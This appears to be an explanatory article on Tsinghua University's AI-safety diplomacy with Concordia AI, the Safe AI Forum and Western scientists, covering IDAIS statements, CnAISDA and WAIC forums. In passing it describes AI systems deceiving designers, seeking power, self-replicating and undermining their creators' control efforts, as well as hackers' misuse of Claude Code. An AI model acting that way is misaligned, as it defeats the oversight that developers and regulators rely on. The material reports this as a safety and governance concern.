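# Tsinghua University's ties with Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum and Western AI safety organizations

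## Tsinghua's institutes and their partners in AI safety

Tsinghua University is a state university in Beijing and one of China's leading schools of science and engineering. Several of its institutes work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They do much of that work with two small organizations (Concordia AI in Beijing and the Safe AI Forum in the United States), American think tanks, and scientists at Western universities. Most of the joint work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The partners worry about people using these models for attacks and about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

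Few people are involved in these ties, and a Western researcher who wants to discuss catastrophic AI risk with Chinese counterparts will often end up talking to a Tsinghua professor. Observers disagree about the value of that contact. Some think agreement among scientists helps governments agree later. Others care less about treaties and expect shared forums and reports to spread safety practices between countries. Skeptics would keep the ties narrow, either because they bind nobody or because they carry risks of their own. Each position depends on who takes part, who pays for the meetings, and how close the Chinese participants are to the Chinese state.

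### The Tsinghua institutes

The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) focuses on policy. It makes recommendations for China's own AI rules, studies how other countries govern AI, and holds international conferences where frontier risks come up. Its dean is Xue Lan, a public-policy scholar. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chaired an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which in 2021 published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. He has regular contact with foreigners as dean of the Schwarzman Scholars master's program, where about 80 percent of the students come from outside China.

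Tsinghua's technical work on AI safety takes place at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the newer College of AI, both led by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. IIIS runs the "Yao Class", an undergraduate program whose graduates have gone on to some of the country's leading AI start-ups and research institutions. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and one of the bluntest Chinese voices on AI safety. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), which Shanghai hosts each July with government backing, he told the audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

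The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) grew up around Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who still led it in mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Its people have long discussed AI and national security with American think tanks. As early as 2019, Fu led the drafting of AI principles, one of which held that AI should be safe and controllable.

Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, seems to be involved in these ties more as an individual than on behalf of the institute. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In October 2023, he and Yao also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua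 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum

Neither organization is part of Tsinghua, and they are quite unlike each other.

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, a term that doesn't specify whether it is legally a company or a non-profit. It has offices in Beijing and Singapore, according to *Brian Tse*, GovAI's profile of Concordia AI's founder and chief executive. In *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tse said he got his start in AI at Tsinghua about ten years earlier, moved to Britain to work on AI governance, and advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release its early language models. He then returned to Beijing, where he helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write a set of ethics principles and founded Concordia AI "around that time". He gave no year,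 but the order of events suggests 2019 or soon after.

Tse described three lines of work at Concordia AI. It sits on national committees that set safety standards and advises government bodies. It helps Chinese AI labs write safety frameworks. It also convenes experts in China and abroad and publishes research in English on what China is doing about AI safety.

Concordia AI's funding is harder to trace. The first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, described the group as "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups." That leaves foundations, companies and private donors, but the statement named none, and there is no published figure for funding from these sources. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of recommended AI safety grants includes none to Concordia AI between 2021 and 2026.

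Even if the denial is accurate and Concordia AI's funding is independent, the organization still has ties to the state. According to GovAI's profile, Tse advises WAIC on governance, sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, and serves as an AI expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology. These roles are a strength for an organization that wants to influence Chinese standards, but they also mean that foreigners should not mistake Concordia AI for an outside critic of Chinese policy.

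The Safe AI Forum describes itself in *Our mission* as a US charity with 501(c)(3) tax status and names IDAIS as its flagship program. It began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does AI safety research. FAR.AI's pages date its independence differently. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* puts the split in the second half of 2024, while the announcement *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (May 2025) reports that the two teams had finished the handover by then. Both can be true, since the forum obtained its charity status before it took over its activities. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, joined the new board in a personal capacity.

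Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which Heide runs. He previously researched Chinese AI policy at GovAI and Chinese technology policy at three other research groups, according to his FAR.AI profile. In March 2026 he took a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI to discuss safety with Yao and his colleagues.

Several of the forum's funders publish their grants:

| Funder | Amount | Year |
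|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (paid to FAR.AI) | $580,000 | 2024 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the same fund (for IDAIS) | $500,000 | 2024 |
| Packard Foundation (for IDAIS) | $300,000 | 2025 |
| Packard Foundation (for IDAIS) | $150,000 | 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy (two grants, for work on AI policy) | $1,167,513 | no date given |

The figures, which total about $2.7 million, come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, and Good Ventures, the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, and the rest of the money comes from American philanthropy. None of the listed money comes from a government or from China. The list may be incomplete, because private donors are not required to announce their gifts.

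### Track II dialogue, and professors who advise the state

Track II dialogues are organized talks between non-officials of different countries, often held with their governments' knowledge but not binding on any government. Talks between governments are called Track I, and talks that include both officials and non-officials are called Track 1.5. The clearest example of Track II at Tsinghua is the CISS meetings with American think tanks. Concordia AI also works in this area. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager there, has Track II dialogues on AI listed among her duties in her Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile.

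An official in government talks speaks from instructions and can commit a ministry, while a professor in unofficial talks signs only as an individual, and nobody has to act on the signature. But the professor can try out ideas that would seem like concessions if an official raised them, and can keep talking in years when official talks have stopped. The two kinds of talks can also run at the same time. China and the United States opened an official dialogue on AI in May 2026, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, and the unofficial meetings continued.

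However, the term "non-official" is ambiguous on the Chinese side. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China are often a main channel for policy ideas. They supply technical knowledge and foreign perspectives, and many advise senior Communist Party leaders. University presidents are generally party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national ones. A Tsinghua professor may hold no government office and still influence people who do. Xue advises the State Council, Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, and Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry.

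Tsinghua's closeness to China's government is a reason both to talk to it and to be cautious. People who favor dialogue see that closeness as the main attraction, since an American professor who comes home from a workshop usually has no comparable route to the White House. A skeptic can conclude from it that Western participants are talking to people who cannot stray far from the official position, and that whatever those people learn may also reach the government.

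### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) formalized these relationships. An AI safety institute is a national body, usually backed by government, that tests advanced AI or researches its risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. A year later, ten members launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco. China was not among them, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the sessions. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford's DigiChina project, attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of an institute.

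By then several Chinese groups were competing for the role. Singer and colleagues describe new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, websites that purported to belong to a Chinese safety institute, and months of rumor without an announcement. The answer, when it came, was to choose nobody in particular. CnAISDA is a network of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
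- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

CCID is unlike the others. It is under the industry ministry, has little to do with AI, and coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the national semiconductor association. It also has an arm that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be there to handle administration, or to represent industrial development among people focused on safety.

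CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Some sources give the date as June 2025, which is when the Carnegie Endowment published the paper by Singer and colleagues. I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears Yao's given name, hosted the event, and Yao and Xue were both on the program. Fu does not appear on the association's website, but she published a newspaper article about the launch. The website lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

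DigiChina translates the network's Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety, the reverse of the English name. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and Chinese policy thinkers had worked on their own idea of "AI security" for years before Western-style AI safety arrived. CAICT published a framework for it in 2018. A foreign visitor and a Chinese official can therefore both endorse *anquan* while thinking of different dangers.

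Singer and colleagues concluded that the association's main function was to represent China in international conversations, and that it also gave the government some advice. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself. Some of its members did, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy, though the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear. The association had no formal secretariat, and DigiChina had found no director, only a list of ten "experts" without stated roles. The association's leaders claimed government support. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible, though the exact relationship was unclear, and suspected that Beijing backed the project mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions.

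That description still fitted in July 2026, except that testing had moved to the center of the conversation. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a session that CnAISDA held at WAIC on July 18 about testing frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes: CISS, IIIS and I-AIIG. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for grading how mature an AI system's safety measures are.

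But this was the members' work, presented under the association's name. Tsinghua's account says that CnAISDA "will continue to advance research" on evaluation, but doesn't mention any tests the association had run, or a director, staff or budget. Seventeen months after Paris, CnAISDA could bring Chinese evaluators and foreign delegates together, but a British or American official who wanted a Chinese model tested would still have had to ask one of its members.

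## Scientists' meetings and joint statements through the Safe AI Forum

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have even less organizational structure than CnAISDA. A few dozen scientists and policy experts meet for a few days, agree on a short text, and sign it in their own names. The argument for doing this is that governments may not trust each other's warnings about AI. When a Chinese official warns about its dangers, an American official may suspect an attempt to slow American companies down, and Chinese officials may be just as suspicious of American warnings. If leading scientists from both countries have already agreed in writing on which dangers are real, negotiators can start from that agreement.

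Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They hoped from the start to "inform intergovernmental processes", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research center. Yao's appeal was to "work together as a global community". Russell said that if developers can't show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

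Supporters compare IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons from 1957 on. Pugwash grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* makes the comparison, though the magazine belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the IDAIS meetings. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 also wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments during the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

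| Meeting | Date | Hosts | Tsinghua signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |
| Beijing | March 10–11, 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying |
| Venice | September 5–8, 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, Xue, Fu, He Tianxing, Tang Jie |
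| Shanghai | July 22–25, 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu, He, Xu Wei |
| London | April 17–19, 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Yao and Zhang, possibly others |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* is the source for the names at the first four meetings. Fu signs without an affiliation. He and Xu work at Yao's institute, IIIS, while Tang is a Tsinghua professor and chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. Zhang took part in Venice but isn't listed as a signatory there. For London, Tsinghua University names only Yao and Zhang from its own staff.

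### From Oxford to Shanghai

The Oxford group released its statement on October 31, 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centers. Developers of frontier models would have to accept independent audits and spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The group also called for "clear red lines", meaning things no AI system should be allowed to do, but didn't specify what they should be. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately.

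Five months later the Beijing group did. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories held that no AI system should:

- **Replicate or improve on its own:** "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Seek power:** "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
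- **Help develop weapons:** make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Carry out cyberattacks:** "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- **Deceive:** consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

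Words like "unduly" and "substantially" are imprecise enough that two laboratories could run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a line. Deception is even harder to judge, because a model that crossed that line would be misleading the people testing it.

The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They also proposed that countries should have to meet global safety standards, checked by international audit, to keep access to global markets. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The IDAIS organizers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but they don't name the officials.

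The Venice meeting focused mainly on enforcement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The group made three proposals in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The first was that national safety authorities work through an international body on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans.

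The second was a "safety assurance framework", in which regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be nearing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

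The third proposal was for research on how one state could verify another's claims about its AI systems without seeing its secrets. The signatories had in mind outside audits, software logs and possibly mechanisms built into AI chips. They asked governments and philanthropists to pay for the research through global funds worth "a significant fraction" of AI research spending. The statement no longer included the one-third figure that the Beijing group had repeated.

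The technology site Futurism complained that the Venice text was "relatively vague" about the risks. That is fair if the text is read alone, but the signatories were building on the Beijing list. The more serious gap is that they left the thresholds to be set later, and developers can't comply with them until then.

When the group met in Shanghai in July 2025, deception, previously last on the list, was central to the discussion. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They again asked for safety evaluations before release, monitoring afterward, and red lines that an international body could verify. They also wanted more research into systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe after the fact. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted that much of this repeated earlier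 statements, and that the main change was that the signatories now described these risks as present, while earlier groups had mostly described them as lying in the future. Tse was one of the signatories.

The scientists again presented their text to senior Chinese officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed in Shanghai, also met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao also attended that meeting. According to Concordia AI, the official accounts of Hinton's meetings with officials don't include the specific risks they discussed.

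### London and its one-year forecast

The London meeting, held at the Royal Society in April 2026, was narrower and more practical than the others. Its statement is mostly about people who use AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and mentions loss of control only near the end. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, includes the full statement in English and Chinese.

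The Oxford, Beijing and Venice signatories had addressed states in general, but the London group gave "the US and China in particular" special responsibility for coordination. It asked them to work together against non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. This choice of subject made political sense because both governments have reason to fear such actors and can say so without accusing each other.

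To guard against cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments to urgently harden critical infrastructure and build their own capacity to test frontier models. Governments and developers would agree on a level of hacking ability that triggers testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signatories wanted this written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Trusted defenders would get early access to fix flaws, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous models. Delaying release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and they cannot be recalled afterward.

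The biological part was similar, with some additions. Developers of open-weight models would filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, since safeguards added later are easy to remove. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen their orders. Governments would get early access to models with potentially dangerous biological abilities, under a graded system like laboratory biosafety levels.

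In the statement's boldest passage, the signatories forecast that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, and they judged that some damage was already likely. It is unclear what "minimal capacity" means. The official Chinese translation refers to actors with extremely limited resources, while Tsinghua's English news report has "minimal technical capacity", which would include a well-funded group without technical skills. The English and Chinese texts also give different stakes: trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

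In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made a similar forecast, warning that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

Past attacks are harder to match to the forecast. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a Transformer interview about his international safety report, Bengio cited a late-2025 case in which hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He warned that AI was getting better at helping hackers far faster than defenders were learning to detect and block them.

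That case supports the London group's call for tighter controls on who can use the most capable models. It doesn't show that unskilled people now have state-level capabilities, because the suspected attackers were a group backed by the Chinese state. The forecast also runs until April 2027, and defenders are least likely to notice the most capable attackers.

A later prediction by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre showed how fragile the "common threat" idea is. On November 3, 2026, the agency said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was likely the best equipped to carry out such operations, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Britain of politicizing cybersecurity, but its spokesperson, Mao Ning,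 also called AI-related cyber risk "a common challenge facing all countries" and proposed new rules under the United Nations, as reported in Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). China's official position was therefore compatible with the London statement, but the British agency was mainly worried about China, which half the signatories' effort was meant to bring in.

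### Contact between the meetings

The same people also work together outside IDAIS. In May 2024 the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", whose 25 authors included Yao, Zhang and Xue from Tsinghua alongside Bengio, Hinton and Russell. They repeated the call for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, and to halt their development if worrying abilities appeared. The article is probably a better guide than a two-page statement to what the Tsinghua authors were willing to defend, because scientists have to argue for their proposals in a journal article.

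The Safe AI Forum stays in contact with Tsinghua between meetings. Fynn Heide visited the College of AI in March 2026 as part of a longer trip, about six weeks before the London meeting. On March 3 the forum held a workshop at Peking University for more than twenty Chinese and American participants, including Tsinghua scholars. They discussed international AI agreements and the prospects for US-China cooperation that year, according to Peking University iGCU's *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026). On March 6 the delegation visited I-AIIG, where experts from CnAISDA and CAICT joined the meeting, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). Neither the forum nor Tsinghua announced a joint project afterward.

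On April 30, Xue Lan spoke on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired the public meeting, where American and Chinese scholars warned of existential risks from AI and asked for more international cooperation, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The other speakers included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements, and David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who had co-written the *Science* article with Xue. Xue advises China's cabinet, and such advisers rarely make this argument in person to an American senator. But Sanders caucused with the Senate minority and could not commit the US government to anything.

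### Has any of it moved governments?

The joint statements are not enforceable against states, and the organizers have never claimed they are. Bengio told Transformer that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

The guest list is also a weakness. Of the 32 people who signed in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier statements. Six people signed all of the first four: Yao, Bengio, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, Heide, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Heide and Gleave run the organizations behind the series. An outsider learns little about what other scientists think when people who already worry about extreme risks repeatedly meet and agree about them. The signatures of two CAICT staff members and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun in Shanghai are more informative, because these three had not signed before.

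There is some evidence of influence. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says the Oxford and Beijing statements "informed" later official negotiations, which could mean anything from background reading for a negotiator to a clause in an agreement. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA partly to the growing involvement of prominent Chinese figures in international forums and statements, but their examples are the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk, not IDAIS.

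Chinese leaders have also come to talk more like the signatories. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", a remark collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to stop the most dangerous AI development, so it has reason to look for hopeful quotes. Three months after the London meeting, the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned that frontier AI posed potential threats to critical infrastructure. Yao and Xue may well have influenced this language, given their access. But Western intelligence agencies were giving the same warning by then, and Chinese officials could have reached the same conclusion from news reports.

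In 2025 Hinton and Bengio joined a much larger group of public figures in asking governments to agree on binding red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as described in CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. Governments had still not reached such an agreement in early December 2026.

Defenders of IDAIS can reply that early arms-control talks looked no better. The 22 scientists who met at Pugwash in 1957 also had no power to bind anyone, and the first nuclear test ban treaty came six years later. IDAIS is only three years old, so this is a reasonable argument for patience, but many scientists' meetings never lead to a treaty and are forgotten.

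In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deadlocked over how to detect secret underground nuclear tests. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed sealed, unmanned seismic stations, which would record tremors without letting foreign inspectors roam the country. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to John F. Kennedy that December. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests out. Even so, the scientists had given the negotiators a specific device to argue about. IDAIS has listed what such devices should do for AI, most fully in Venice, but has not yet produced one.

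Pugwash also had better connections on the American side. Jerome Wiesner attended its Moscow conference in late 1960 and was Kennedy's science adviser by early 1961. Xue and Fu give IDAIS comparable access to the Chinese government, but its best-known Western members are academics without such access in Washington. In 1957 governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies now build most frontier models, and few of them have attended IDAIS meetings. Anthropic, Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun each had an employee or executive who signed at least one of the first four statements, but nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

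In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS argues that scientists could still help with verification for AI, as seismologists tried to do for nuclear test bans. Dong wants researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which capabilities need testing, what evidence a developer should produce before release, and how outsiders can check it "without exposing model weights or trade secrets". Dong also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove all the politics. A seismometer measures the same tremor whoever owns it, but the result of an AI safety test depends on the questions chosen, and American and Chinese evaluators may choose different ones.

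## Forums and reports with Concordia AI and at the World AI Conference

At a 2024 forum in Shanghai, Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described an approach he called "safety in parallel" rather than "safety by agreement", according to Concordia AI. He thought national leaders might struggle to agree on AI safety right away, so policy and technical experts in the United States and China should start by discussing best practices. Those discussions might help prepare a high-level agreement, but better practices would be useful even without one. The approach has practical appeal because it does not require a treaty, and American and Chinese evaluators are more likely to choose the same questions if they regularly compare their tests.

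Official talks can also lapse easily. Xiao (2026) notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the US and Chinese governments discussed AI formally in May 2024 and then not again for two years. In those two years, Concordia AI, Tsinghua's institutes and CnAISDA between them held at least five meetings where Chinese and foreign specialists discussed AI safety. Laboratories can adopt better tests without a treaty, and they usually lose little by sharing them.

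### Hong Kong, Singapore and Melbourne

The best-documented case began in Hong Kong in December 2023, at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. I-AIIG had run the forum since 2020 with support from several UN agencies. That year Tsinghua held it jointly with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology for the first time, and Concordia AI chaired the session on frontier AI safety.

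Zhang Bo, a founding figure of Chinese AI research and honorary dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened the session. He wanted a robust, interpretable "third generation of AI." Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained his company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tightens security standards as models become more dangerous. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI, talked about predicting how models might progress. Sellitto and Ba then joined a panel with Zhou Bowen, a Tsinghua professor at the time, who predicted that aligning a model with human values would one day take more computing power than training it.

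At the end, Concordia AI released a draft report in Chinese, "Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety", co-written with I-AIIG, Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI described it as a list of potential practices for developers, along with relevant Chinese and international policies, and planned a public version for 2024. It is unclear whether that version came out. The English announcement doesn't list the practices, so it is hard to tell whether any developer adopted them.

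The forum met in Singapore in December 2024. Concordia AI held a closed workshop alongside it with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, for more than 20 people from over six countries. According to Concordia AI's summary, it might have been too early for formal testing standards, and building open sets of tests together was a more promising step. Participants also discussed restricting models with sensitive biological knowledge to vetted users, but didn't agree on it. The London scientists' statement included similar identity checks 16 months later.

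In November 2025 Tsinghua and three other universities co-hosted the forum in Melbourne. Stuart Russell warned that deploying systems nobody fully understands could lead to accidents "perhaps on the scale of Chernobyl". But the theme was inclusion, and other speakers talked about road safety, young people's mental health and unequal access to technology, according to I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025). That account doesn't mention Concordia AI, and neither it nor the Singapore summary mentions the Hong Kong draft. The series kept people in touch, but there is no sign that anyone used it to finish the report.

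### Three years of safety sessions in Shanghai

WAIC is the more regular meeting place. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance there in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Tsinghua's role in them varied considerably, and a Tsinghua professor speaking at another organization's forum does not mean that the university hosted it.

| Event | Organizer | Tsinghua's role | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
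| Frontier safety forum, July 5, 2024 | Concordia AI | Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan spoke | Recordings of the talks |
| Development and safety plenary, July 26, 2025 | CnAISDA | Yao and Xue took part; Tsinghua helped release the commitments | Updated company safety commitments |
| Early warning workshop, July 2025 | Concordia AI, CISS, I-AIIG, Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups | Two institutes co-hosted | None announced |
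| Public governance forum, July 18, 2026 | I-AIIG and two partners | Organized it | Draft AI capacity index; framework for AI agents |
| Closed evening session, July 18, 2026 | CnAISDA | Three institutes co-hosted | None announced |
| Frontier and agent safety forum, July 19, 2026 | Concordia AI | Xue took part | New version of a risk monitor; draft emergency-response report |

Some of the 2024 talks included detailed advice that engineers could use. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, advised testers to check whether a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt, to test whole systems as well as the model alone, and to compare the help a model gives with what anyone could find by searching the web. He also wanted shared definitions for terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

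Zhang Ya-Qin proposed at the same forum that 10 percent of AI research and development should go to safety. He had signed the Oxford statement eight months earlier and the *Science* article that May, and both recommended at least a third. Perhaps he thought 10 percent was what Chinese companies would accept.

In 2025 CnAISDA held the first WAIC plenary devoted explicitly to safety. CAICT led the release there of updated voluntary commitments for companies, together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss. Signatories promise to set up safety teams and test their models, among other things. The new version added promises to prevent "frontier" risks and to exchange best practices internationally, and five new signatories brought the total to 22. Concordia AI noted that the text does not define frontier risks. The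 website for the commitments lists 43 common practices but gives little detail on what any one company does.

The workshop on early warning and crisis coordination was a closer partnership, because CISS and I-AIIG hosted it with Concordia AI and Western research groups. It followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), but nothing public connects it to the workshop.

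The three events of July 2026 had quite different subjects. I-AIIG's public forum drew more than 300 people and was mostly about helping countries build and govern AI, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries. Zhu Xufeng, who heads Tsinghua's public policy school, launched a framework for governing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It covers assessing what agents can do, classifying the threats and responding to them.

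That evening's closed CnAISDA session dealt much more directly with frontier safety. Yao named three main risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He argued that countries would build trust through open methods and tests that others can reproduce. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognize each other's safety standards, according to Tsinghua University. Mutual recognition would let developers avoid repeating the same test, but each country would have to trust the other's testers.

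Concordia AI's forum the next morning brought together about 20 experts and policymakers, according to CRI's *AI 안전 거버넌스 성과 상하이서 집중 발표* (2026). Bengio warned that safeguards might still improve more slowly than capabilities. Concordia AI and its partners released a database of more than 200 risk benchmarks and a draft report on responding to AI emergencies, according to Xinhua's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

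### The Singapore Consensus and other shared documents

The most substantial joint document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out of a meeting that Singapore organized in May 2026. It sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think safety researchers should work on. The lead writers were Casper of Harvard, Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, which also helped run the secretariat. Tse, Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the 14-member steering committee with Bengio, Russell and Meserole.

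The Consensus also drew contributors from more companies than IDAIS has. Employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Ant Group, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed as individuals, as did someone from Britain's AI Security Institute. The list of contributors includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, three of the Chinese developers whose open-weight models matter most.

That is a pity, because the advice on open-weight models is some of the most practical in the document. The contributors estimated that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They wanted research on three safeguards in particular:

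- **Worst-case testing:** before release, testers deliberately retrain the model for harmful purposes, to see what an attacker could get out of it.
- **Data filtering:** developers remove dangerous material before training. The contributors considered this the hardest safeguard to strip out afterward.
- **Durable unlearning:** researchers look for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, then check that nobody can easily train it back in.

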